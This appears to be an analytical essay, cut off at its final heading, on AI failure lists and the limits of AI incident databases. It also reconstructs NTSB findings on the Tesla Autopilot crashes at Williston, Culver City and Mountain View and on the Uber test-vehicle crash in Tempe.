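*2017 in Review* (2017), from the technology site Synced, lists ten AI failures, including the Facebook agents, and Synced's *2018 in Review* (2018) lists ten more. Both lists collect what one journalist, Tony Peng, and his editor found noteworthy, so counting the entries shows only how many failures attracted attention.

In the table below, a prototype is a system still in a laboratory or on a demonstration stage, a test is a trial of a system in its intended setting, and a product is a system in regular use. "Error in use" means a wrong or unwanted result when nobody was attacking or misusing the system.

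| Kind | Prototype | Test | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in use | 3: Facebook agents, paint names, World Cup forecasts | 3: Las Vegas shuttle, Uber's test vehicle, Amazon's recruiting tool | 6: Echo blaring music, Alexa ordering dollhouses, Allo emoji, jaywalking camera, IBM Watson, Google Photos | 12 |
| Deliberate attack | 1: altered stop signs | 0 | 3: Face ID, HSBC voice ID, Google image recognition | 4 |
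| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 1: deepfake pornography | 1 |
| Failed demonstration | 2: LG's Cloi, Boston Dynamics' Atlas | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dubious claim | 0 | 0 | 1: Faception's face analysis | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 11 | 20 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Amazon disputes how far it used its recruiting tool, so labeling it a "test" is a compromise. The startup Faception, which claimed to read IQ from faces, counts as having a product only because it was promoting one. The person who fooled HSBC's voice recognition was a BBC reporter's twin brother, not a researcher, and he needed seven tries.

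Only six of the twenty entries describe products failing in ordinary use, and those six vary greatly in seriousness. A camera in Ningbo detected a Chinese billionaire's face in an advertisement on a passing bus and identified the billionaire as a jaywalker. Google Photos merged three ski pictures and made a man look like a mountain. Watson, also among the six, was recommending cancer treatments. The four attacks show that a weakness exists, but not how often it causes trouble. The Vietnamese company Bkav, for example, unlocked an iPhone X with a $150 mask, but it first had to scan its subject's face.

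The Uber crash in Tempe is the only entry in which anyone died. Neither list includes an Autopilot crash, although the NTSB's Williston report and the death in Mountain View both date from those two years.

Peng also dated the Tempe crash to March 28, 2018, ten days too late. He wrongly attributed the Facebook agents' cryptic exchanges to a "grammar coding oversight". The exchanges came from a reward that took no account of English, not from faulty grammar code.

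### The evidence in three cases

IBM sold Watson partly as a program that recommends cancer treatments. Stat, a health news outlet, obtained internal IBM documents that contained complaints about it. According to Synced's summary, a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida dismissed the product in crude terms, and some doctors complained of wrong recommendations that could have had severe or even fatal consequences. The documents are good evidence that customers were unhappy, since IBM had no reason to invent complaints about its own product. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because Synced's account doesn't mention any patient harmed by a recommendation or give the number of recommendations the doctors checked.

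Amazon's recruiting tool learned from résumés sent to the company over the previous decade, most of them from men. It reportedly marked down résumés that contained the word "women" or named a women's college. This is plausible, because a program that learns which applicants resemble earlier hires will pick up whatever those hires had in common, even if it is unrelated to the job. Amazon has since abandoned the tool. The company did not deny that the software had produced recommendations, but said it had never used the software to evaluate candidates. The evidence that the model was biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it kept anyone from being hired.

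The Las Vegas shuttle had been carrying passengers for less than two hours in November 2017 when a truck hit it. Synced's heading was "Las Vegas self-driving bus crashes on day one", but TechRepublic reported that the shuttle had detected the truck and stopped before the truck backed into it. Police cited the truck driver for illegal backing, and the city argued that the same sensors on the truck would have prevented the collision. Passengers complained that the shuttle had stayed still while the truck slowly approached. A human driver might well have reversed or used the horn. The incident therefore counts as a collision but not as one that the software caused, and a headline that mentions only a crash doesn't make that distinction.

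### What incident databases can measure

Researchers have since built larger collections. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and depends on news reports. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. But a count of incidents mixes three quantities together, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out. In symbols, their point is roughly

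recorded incidents = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures recorded

As a hypothetical example, suppose people use a system three times as much, its failure rate halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report each failure. The number of reported failures would triple, even though the system had become more reliable.

Only a small and uneven share of AI failures gets recorded. Journalists favor surprising or controversial events, and only a very small fraction of what they report reaches the database, nearly all of it in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. Large English-speaking companies are overrepresented, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for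 Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla and Facebook top the database's list of companies deploying AI, with 39 and 36 incidents. Their systems may have failed unusually often, but both companies also had a great many users and were constantly in the news, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Duplicates can inflate counts of AI failures, even when the lists are short. TechRepublic's ten blunders of 2017 share five entries with Synced's ten failures, so their twenty entries cover only fifteen incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for American cases in which chatbots were linked to self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

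A single entry can also cover thousands of events. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 12 entries for 2025, which together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Two entries accounted for almost all of these, and one of the two was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Counting each entry as one incident gives either of these the same weight as an entry about one person's death.

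Public attention also changes over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as evidence of accelerating harm. Recorded incidents rose to about 2.4 times their 2023 level, but ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. Reporting habits could also raise or lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while failures that have become routine may get less coverage.

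Mengesha and colleagues show how much exposure can matter. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots when seeking support about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
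| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The estimated number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. The estimate relies on the big assumption that OpenAI's figures apply to every company's chatbot. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the conclusion that exposure was growing while the rate fell received only 58.6 percent of the weight.

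Researchers can rarely check a news-based count against a fuller record, but Abraham and colleagues did so for self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California must report collisions to the state within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four incidents in any month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

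Part of this mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, someone following the news-based count would have learned very little about when collisions in California were rising or falling.

Abraham and colleagues also compared incidents with miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was roughly flat and the rate per million miles drifted downward, which they took as a sign that more driving, rather than greater danger, accounted for the incidents. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27 percent of the time if the rate had no real trend.

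Incident databases are more useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur than how often they occur. An accurate entry proves that a kind of failure can happen, and a set of accurate, distinct entries gives a minimum for how often it has happened. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about the cause and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

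The database's staff have seen the press readily treat such material as a measurement. In early 2026 they published an informal blog post describing deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

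## What happened in the Tesla Autopilot crashes?

In three crashes that the NTSB investigated, a Tesla on Autopilot hit an obstacle, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The car hit a truck crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018, and the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, two months later. Tesla offered explanations for the two fatal crashes, Williston and Mountain View, within days or weeks. The NTSB took 16 to 23 months to investigate each crash, and it attributed more of the responsibility to the car's design than Tesla had.

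### How Autopilot drove

Traffic-Aware Cruise Control handled the speed and Autosteer handled the steering. The cruise control used a camera and radar to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the lane was clear, it held the speed the driver had chosen. Behind a slower vehicle, it slowed down and kept a fixed time gap, then returned to the chosen speed once that vehicle moved out of the way. Autosteer used the same sensors, plus short-range ultrasonic ones, to detect the lane markings and keep the car between them. Autosteer ran only when the cruise control was on.

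The cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, separate safety features that Tesla designed to prevent or soften rear-end collisions with vehicles ahead in the same lane.

Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel, so it could not tell whether the driver was watching the road. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, its 2019 report on the Culver City crash, gives the time that car would go without detecting torque before it warned the driver. On a fairly straight divided highway above 45 mph, a message appeared after two minutes, or after three if the car was following another vehicle. Between 8 and 25 mph, the wait was ten minutes. If the driver still didn't respond, the car chimed 15 seconds after the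 message and again 10 seconds after that. Five seconds later it chimed a third time and began slowing to a stop in its lane. At 70 mph with a clear lane ahead, the car could therefore travel nearly three miles before it began to stop, and any detectable torque during that time restarted the count.

The software in the Williston car had been even less strict. Above 45 mph, the first message could take up to five minutes to appear, and at lower speeds it didn't appear at all unless the car was taking a curve. In September 2016, Tesla shortened some of these waits and made Autosteer switch off after three warnings, either for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

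Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The software didn't restrict Autopilot to those roads. Autopilot would run wherever it could detect lane markings, even though the car used GPS and map data to classify roads and cap its cruising speed accordingly.

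### Williston

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway with side roads and private driveways. About two minutes before the crash, he set the cruise control to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way then turned left across his side of the highway. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown.

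The truck driver should have given way, and police cited him for failing to. But NTSB investigators worked out from the slope of the road and the car's speed that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react. The car's data contain no sign that Brown braked or steered, or that any of the car's systems detected the truck.

That second failure was typical of the technology at the time. After the crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. Through the 2016 model year, none of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed their cars' emergency braking to handle crossing traffic. In March 2019, almost three years after the Williston crash, another Tesla hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, according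 to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed its warning message seven times and escalated to the first chime six times, but never to the second. Brown evidently responded to the warnings just enough to keep Autopilot running.

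Investigators couldn't establish what Brown was doing instead of watching the road. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, though damage to two devices left some doubt. WRAL TechWire reported that a month earlier he had credited Autopilot with preventing a collision on an interstate. An experience like that could plausibly make a driver trust the system more than its record with crossing trucks justified.

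### Culver City

Nobody was hurt in the Culver City crash, but it shows most clearly how the car and driver failed together. On January 22, 2018, a 47-year-old man was commuting to Los Angeles in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, driving a 2014 Model S. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing while its crew attended an earlier collision. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last 15 seconds before the crash.

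| Seconds before impact | What was ahead in the lane | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | A vehicle 30 to 46 feet away | Rose from 9 to 18 mph |
| 7 to 4 | A large SUV or pickup, 148 feet away and then 108 | Steady at 21 mph |
| 3 to 0 | The fire truck, with no vehicle in between | Rose from 21 to 31 mph |

The SUV or pickup moved into the next lane to go around the fire truck. The cruise control no longer detected a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated, as it normally does when the lane is clear, toward the speed the driver had set, which was 80 mph in a 65 mph zone. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 feet from the truck, and sounded the collision warning, but the emergency braking never activated.

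An attentive driver could probably have stopped. At 21 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs roughly 70 feet to stop. The speeds in the table imply that the fire truck was more than 100 feet away three seconds before impact. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

This driver said he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device in his left hand. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but couldn't show whether he was using an app.

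Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes and 4 seconds of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that, less than 5 percent. During the final stretch of almost 14 minutes, it displayed four messages telling him to hold the wheel and chimed once. It then detected no hands for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. It gave no further warning because traffic had slowed it below 25 mph, and at that speed it waited ten minutes before warning the driver.

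The alert rules therefore gave the driver the most freedom in stop-and-go traffic, and more freedom behind another vehicle than on a clear road. Tesla may have reasoned that slow crashes are less dangerous and that Autopilot can drive more easily when it has a vehicle to follow. But the vehicle ahead can change lanes in a second or two, leaving the car heading toward a stopped vehicle that had been hidden from view.

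The 78 seconds may understate how much the driver touched the wheel. He said he kept his hand on his knee, lightly touching the bottom of the wheel, which may not have produced enough torque to register. The measurement can also overstate attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. After Williston, the NTSB had called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is mainly a visual task.

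The driver had researched Autopilot before buying the car, and he told investigators that the name was inaccurate because the car didn't fully drive itself. But he also considered Autopilot reliable, and he hadn't read the manual. He seems to have known in general that the car needed supervision, without expecting to have to supervise it on an ordinary commute.

### Why parked vehicles were hard to detect

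Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching, but a moving car approaches a parked truck at the same speed as an overhead sign, a bridge or a guardrail, so this measurement can't tell them apart. A car that braked for every stationary object its radar detected would often brake needlessly, which is dangerous on a freeway. Engineers therefore commonly programmed systems of this period to discount radar echoes from stationary objects unless there was other evidence of an obstacle in the lane.

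The Tesla had to get that evidence from its camera. Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking required the radar and camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. A fire truck parked at an angle looks different from the back of a car. Investigators had no data from the camera, so they couldn't determine exactly where detection failed.

The vehicle ahead hid the fire truck until it changed lanes in the last few seconds, which made the task harder. Engineers call this a cut-out. Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle in this situation, especially above 50 mph. The driver in Culver City was going less than half that speed when the fire truck came into view, so a warning that emphasized higher speeds would not have prepared him well even if he had read it.

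Other carmakers' systems had the same problem. In 2018, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, tested driver assistance in ten models. According to the NTSB, several performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, even when no car ahead had changed lanes to reveal it.

### Mountain View

The Mountain View car hit an obstacle outside its lane. On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Model X south on US Highway 101. To his left, an exit lane for State Route 85 split off from the highway. Between the exit lane and the highway was a gore, a triangle of pavement bordered by white lines. It widened toward the end of a concrete barrier.

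*Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's summary of the NTSB's preliminary findings, describes the car steering left seven seconds before impact. It entered the gore and sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph over the last three seconds, according to the preliminary report as quoted in Fully Loaded's *Vehicle drove into damaged 'crash cushion', according to preliminary US report*. It had been following another car, so the cruise control was presumably returning to its set speed because it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, as in Culver City. Neither Huang nor the car braked.

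The NTSB attributed the steering to "system limitations". A plausible explanation is that Autosteer, which was built to follow the edges of a lane, mistook the white lines around the gore for those edges. The engineer Todd Humphreys, commenting for the laboratory, was struck that "the car was silent" as it drove into the barrier. The software could have alerted the driver only if it had detected its own mistake, and it had apparently classified the wrong path as the right one.

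ABC7 News reported from NTSB documents that Autopilot had steered the car toward the same spot on earlier trips and that Huang had taken control to stay in his lane. Tesla said its owners had driven that stretch with Autopilot about 85,000 times without any accident it knew of, according to KTVU's *Tesla points finger at missing highway barrier on U.S. Highway 101*. Both can be true, because when a driver corrects the steering in time, the software has failed but no accident occurs. The 85,000 trips therefore reflect how drivers and software performed together, and are weak evidence of how often the software went wrong.

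Huang didn't correct it this time, and the NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The wheel sensor that Autopilot used to check whether drivers were supervising gave little sign of this. According to KQED, it detected his hands three times in the final minute, for 34 seconds in total, though not in the last six seconds. By that measure, he was supervising far better than the driver in Culver City.

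The barrier should have had a working crash attenuator, a cushion that telescopes backward to slow a car more gradually. A Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) says that the California Highway Patrol responded to that crash but never reported the damage to Caltrans, the state transportation department. Caltrans workers discovered the damage on March 20. Staff shortages, storm patrols and the search for a spare delayed the repair until three days after Huang's death.

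The Prius had hit the working cushion at more than 75 mph, faster than the Tesla, and its driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. Data from the Prius showed much lower collision forces, though the comparison is not exact because the cars were different. The NTSB found that Huang would probably also have survived if the cushion had been working, according to The Almanac.

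Vehicles had hit this attenuator at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did, and one of those crashes was fatal. Another crash followed in May 2018. Human drivers evidently found the spot difficult too, so it is a poor place to compare Autopilot with an ideal driver. Drivers there, attentive or not, were also unusually likely to need the attenuator.

### Early accounts against final findings

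Most of what Tesla said about the crashes was true, but it left out facts that pointed toward the car.

| Crash | Early account | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Autopilot didn't notice a white trailer against a bright sky (Tesla) | Tesla hadn't designed the system to identify crossing trucks |
| Williston | First death in a "self-driving" car (press) | The car had driver assistance only |
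| Culver City | Cruise control set to 65 mph (driver) | It was set to 80 mph |
| Mountain View | The damaged barrier made the crash so severe (Tesla) | Confirmed |
| Mountain View | The car had given several warnings (Tesla) | True, but more than 15 minutes before the crash |
| Mountain View | Only an inattentive driver could explain the crash (Tesla) | The driver was inattentive, and Autopilot steered toward the barrier |

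Tesla's June 2016 statement on Williston, reprinted by Traffic Technology Today, also stressed the trailer's height and "extremely rare circumstances". News outlets repeated the part about the bright sky, and DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported that the camera had failed to tell the trailer from the sky. Investigators recovered no camera images of the crash, so they couldn't test this directly. But the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Tesla's explanation has a bigger weakness, which is that it makes the failure sound like bad luck with the light. The system was not built to handle crossing traffic, whatever the color of the trailer or the sky.

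Tesla's description of the warnings in Mountain View changed over two weeks. On March 30, 2018, the company wrote that Huang had received them "earlier in the drive" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Tesla added that he had about five seconds and 150 meters of clear view of the barrier and that the car's logs recorded no action. In April, it said that he must not have been paying attention "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". The full statement, reprinted in *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018), doesn't mention when the warnings came or that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane. The timing became public in June, when the NTSB's preliminary report showed that all the alerts from the final stretch of Autopilot use came more than 15 minutes before impact (The Truth About Cars, *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain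 View*, 2018).

Tesla also lost its place in the investigation because of its April statement. Companies that take part in an NTSB inquiry agree not to release findings while it is under way. In a letter to Elon Musk, the NTSB (2018) wrote that Tesla's statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause, and that the Board had revoked the company's status as a party. Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn by choice because the agreement would have kept information from the public for over a year, according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). The letter describes a call on April 6 in which Musk said that Tesla wanted to stay, and another on April 11 in which the Board's chair told him that Tesla had been removed, which makes it hard to believe that the company left purely by choice. Tesla's objection to the delay was reasonable, though, because the full findings took almost two years and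 the public had an interest in knowing sooner that Autopilot had been on.

### How the NTSB divided the causes

The Board named a probable cause for each crash and sometimes also listed factors that contributed to the crash or the injuries. A probable cause can have several parts.

| Crash | Car's design or software | Tesla driver | Road and other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Contributing: design allowed long inattention and use against the manual's guidance | Cause: inattention due to overreliance on automation | Cause: truck driver failed to yield |
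| Culver City | Cause: design allowed the driver to disengage | Cause: inattention, overreliance, and use against Tesla's guidance | None named |
| Mountain View | Cause: Autopilot steered into the gore. Contributing: ineffective monitoring of the driver | Cause: distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Worsened the injuries: unreported damage and slow repairs to the barrier |

The NTSB called Autopilot's design a contributing factor in the Williston crash in 2017 and part of the probable cause of the Culver City crash in 2019, although the design had failed in much the same way both times. The crashes differed in that a truck driver had broken the law at Williston, while no one comparable was involved at Culver City. Between the two findings, the Board had also recommended changes, including better driver monitoring, and Tesla was the only one of six manufacturers that hadn't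 replied to that recommendation. The 2020 finding on Mountain View went further because the car had not only missed an obstacle but created the danger by leaving its lane.

The Board doesn't assign blame, so what it calls a cause is closer to a factor that would have prevented the crash if it had been different. An attentive driver or a better design could each have prevented the crash, so naming either the driver or the car as a cause doesn't clear the other.

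### Was misuse the driver's problem or Tesla's?

Tesla argued that it had told drivers the truth. It had told them in the manual and on the screen that Autopilot needed an alert driver with hands on the wheel, and the car repeated the reminder each time Autopilot was switched on. In its April 2018 statement, the company wrote that liability rests on "a broken promise, and there was none here". It added that, according to Huang's family, he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that exact location, yet he had used it there anyway. Tesla also cited favorable crash statistics, including a federal figure of 40 percent fewer crashes, and warned that a false impression that Autopilot was dangerous would lead to more deaths.

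Huang's knowledge of the fault is the hardest point to answer. He had seen and corrected it before, and he was probably playing a game as he approached the place where it happened. The statistics are less relevant to the dispute, because a system could reduce crashes on average and still have a monitoring method that contributed to this one.

The NTSB replied that manufacturers should design for how people actually behave. When the Board concluded the Mountain View case, its chair, Robert Sumwalt, criticized a "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology" (The Nation Thailand, *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, 2020). Tesla could foresee the misuse because its cars recorded it. Brown's Model S logged his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, and most of the data from such cars eventually reached the company.

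In his statement on the Williston crash, Christopher Hart argued against relying on the manual. He wrote that very few owners read it, and some open it only twice a year to reset the clock. Those who do read it may forget it or test the car's limits. Even a careful reader could misunderstand the instruction to use Autopilot "only on highways and limited access roads", since US-27A is arguably a highway. Hart also thought the name "Autopilot" misled people. Airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when their autopilot is on, but the public may conclude that the system does everything.

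Tesla's argument about what it promised also doesn't cover people to whom it promised nothing. The Mountain View crash involved two other cars and slightly injured one of their drivers, who had no say in whether Huang used Autopilot. Federal law defines a safety defect by unreasonable risk, so a product can be defective even if it matches its manual.

NHTSA was nevertheless closer to Tesla's view at the time. In its June 2020 response to the Mountain View recommendations, NHTSA (2020) repeated that a Level 2 system requires a fully engaged driver and that it saw no need for a defect investigation of Autopilot, though it opened one in August 2021. It also rejected the NTSB's request for a way to verify that carmakers confine these systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA wrote that a single objective test for all these systems would be extraordinarily difficult and perhaps impossible, because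 the conditions include road type, weather, light, traffic and speed, and the systems differ widely and change with software updates.

That is a reasonable objection to a universal test but a weaker defense of Tesla. Its cars already classified the road they were on, and the company could have used that information to make Autopilot unavailable outside limited-access highways, without solving the problem for every carmaker and every kind of weather.

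### Would better safeguards have helped?

No single safeguard under discussion at the time would have applied to all three crashes. Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have kept it off on US-27A, so Brown would have had to steer the car himself. The restriction would have made no difference in Culver City or Mountain View, because both crashes happened on the kind of freeway Tesla recommended for Autopilot.

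Shorter limits on hands-off driving might have helped in Culver City. The Williston report describes a United Nations regulation that was then due to take effect in early 2018. It required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off after a minute. A car following those rules would have warned the Culver City driver more than three minutes before the crash. But he might still have touched the wheel and gone back to whatever he was doing, as Brown apparently did after each warning.

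Even the 15-second rule would not have helped in Mountain View, where only six seconds passed between the last detected touch and the impact. Detecting Huang's distraction would have required checking where he was looking. Like Tesla, several other carmakers, including Mercedes, BMW, Audi and Volvo, relied on steering torque, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls this predominant method inadequate. But General Motors already sold an alternative in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which had an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head. The car's Super Cruise system would disengage if the driver didn't look ahead.

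## Why did Uber's test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe?

The software in Uber's test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, which left plenty of time to stop. But it didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard in that situation, relying on the operator to do so. Unlike the Teslas, the vehicle had a camera facing the operator, but Uber's supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The video of the crash shows the operator looking down for five of the last six seconds.

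### The last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, the Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, heading north in the right lane of Mill Avenue. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the left, where there was no crosswalk. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The NTSB used the vehicle's data to reconstruct what the software computed.

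| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
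| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new, and Herzberg's label changed at least seven times.

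The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to use some history, though at most a few tenths of a second. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A straight line through all the positions it had recorded would have led into the SUV's lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. That might have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds, the plan was no longer possible. The SUV slowed a little in the final seconds, but only because its route turned right at the next intersection.

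### Rules that held back the brakes

Bloomberg's Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed* that the car had no programming to recognize and react to jaywalkers. This is nearly correct. The software could recognize pedestrians, but it didn't assign the goal of crossing to people away from crosswalks. It could predict that they would cross only by projecting from their speed, which required it to keep labeling them as pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

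Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. In effect, the company had left it to the operators to avoid hitting them.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity. It also did so if the deceleration would have to change faster than 5 m/s³ (engineers call this rate of change jerk). At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

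In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression." The delay was meant to prevent violent maneuvers in response to false alarms, and it gave the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The NTSB found that the alert came only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described an alert at the start.

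If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

Under these rules, the car would brake hard in few real emergencies. An emergency by definition required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second of driving toward the same obstacle, the car would need to brake even harder. It would normally brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the software had misjudged it at first. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in an unfinished system, where false alarms were to be expected. It objected that Uber had combined the suppression with a refusal to soften impacts, and had too few other safeguards.

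### Could the car have stopped?

When the software recognized the emergency, the SUV was going 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second, and had about 22 meters to go. At a constant 7 m/s², it would have needed

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 meters

It was therefore too late to stop within Uber's limits, but not too late to slow down a great deal. Braking at 7 m/s² for the whole 22 meters would have given

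impact speed = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 meters per second, or 18 mph

The jerk limit removes most of that benefit. If the deceleration starts at zero and grows by 5 m/s² every second, the SUV covers the 22 meters in about 1.2 seconds and loses only 8 mph, so it hits her at about 35 mph. The SUV was already braking gently for the turn, and including that lowers the estimate to roughly 30 mph.

The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

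| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| Slowing for the turn only (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², within the jerk limit | 30 to 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds | 15 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1 meter short |

The last row is an ideal case, because real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. But even a collision at 15 or 18 mph would have been much easier to survive than one at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² would also have given Herzberg about 0.4 more seconds to walk clear, though that might not have been enough.

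Changing any one of Uber's rules would have made little difference. If the company had kept the one-second suppression but let the car brake to reduce the force of an impact, the brakes would have had only 0.2 seconds to act, enough to slow the car by about 2 mph. If it had dropped the suppression and allowed such braking but kept the jerk limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 mph or more.

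Earlier recognition would have helped far more. Within both of Uber's braking limits, the SUV needed about 40 meters to stop. It was that far from Herzberg roughly 2.1 seconds before impact, and by then it had been detecting her for three and a half seconds.

### The system Uber switched off

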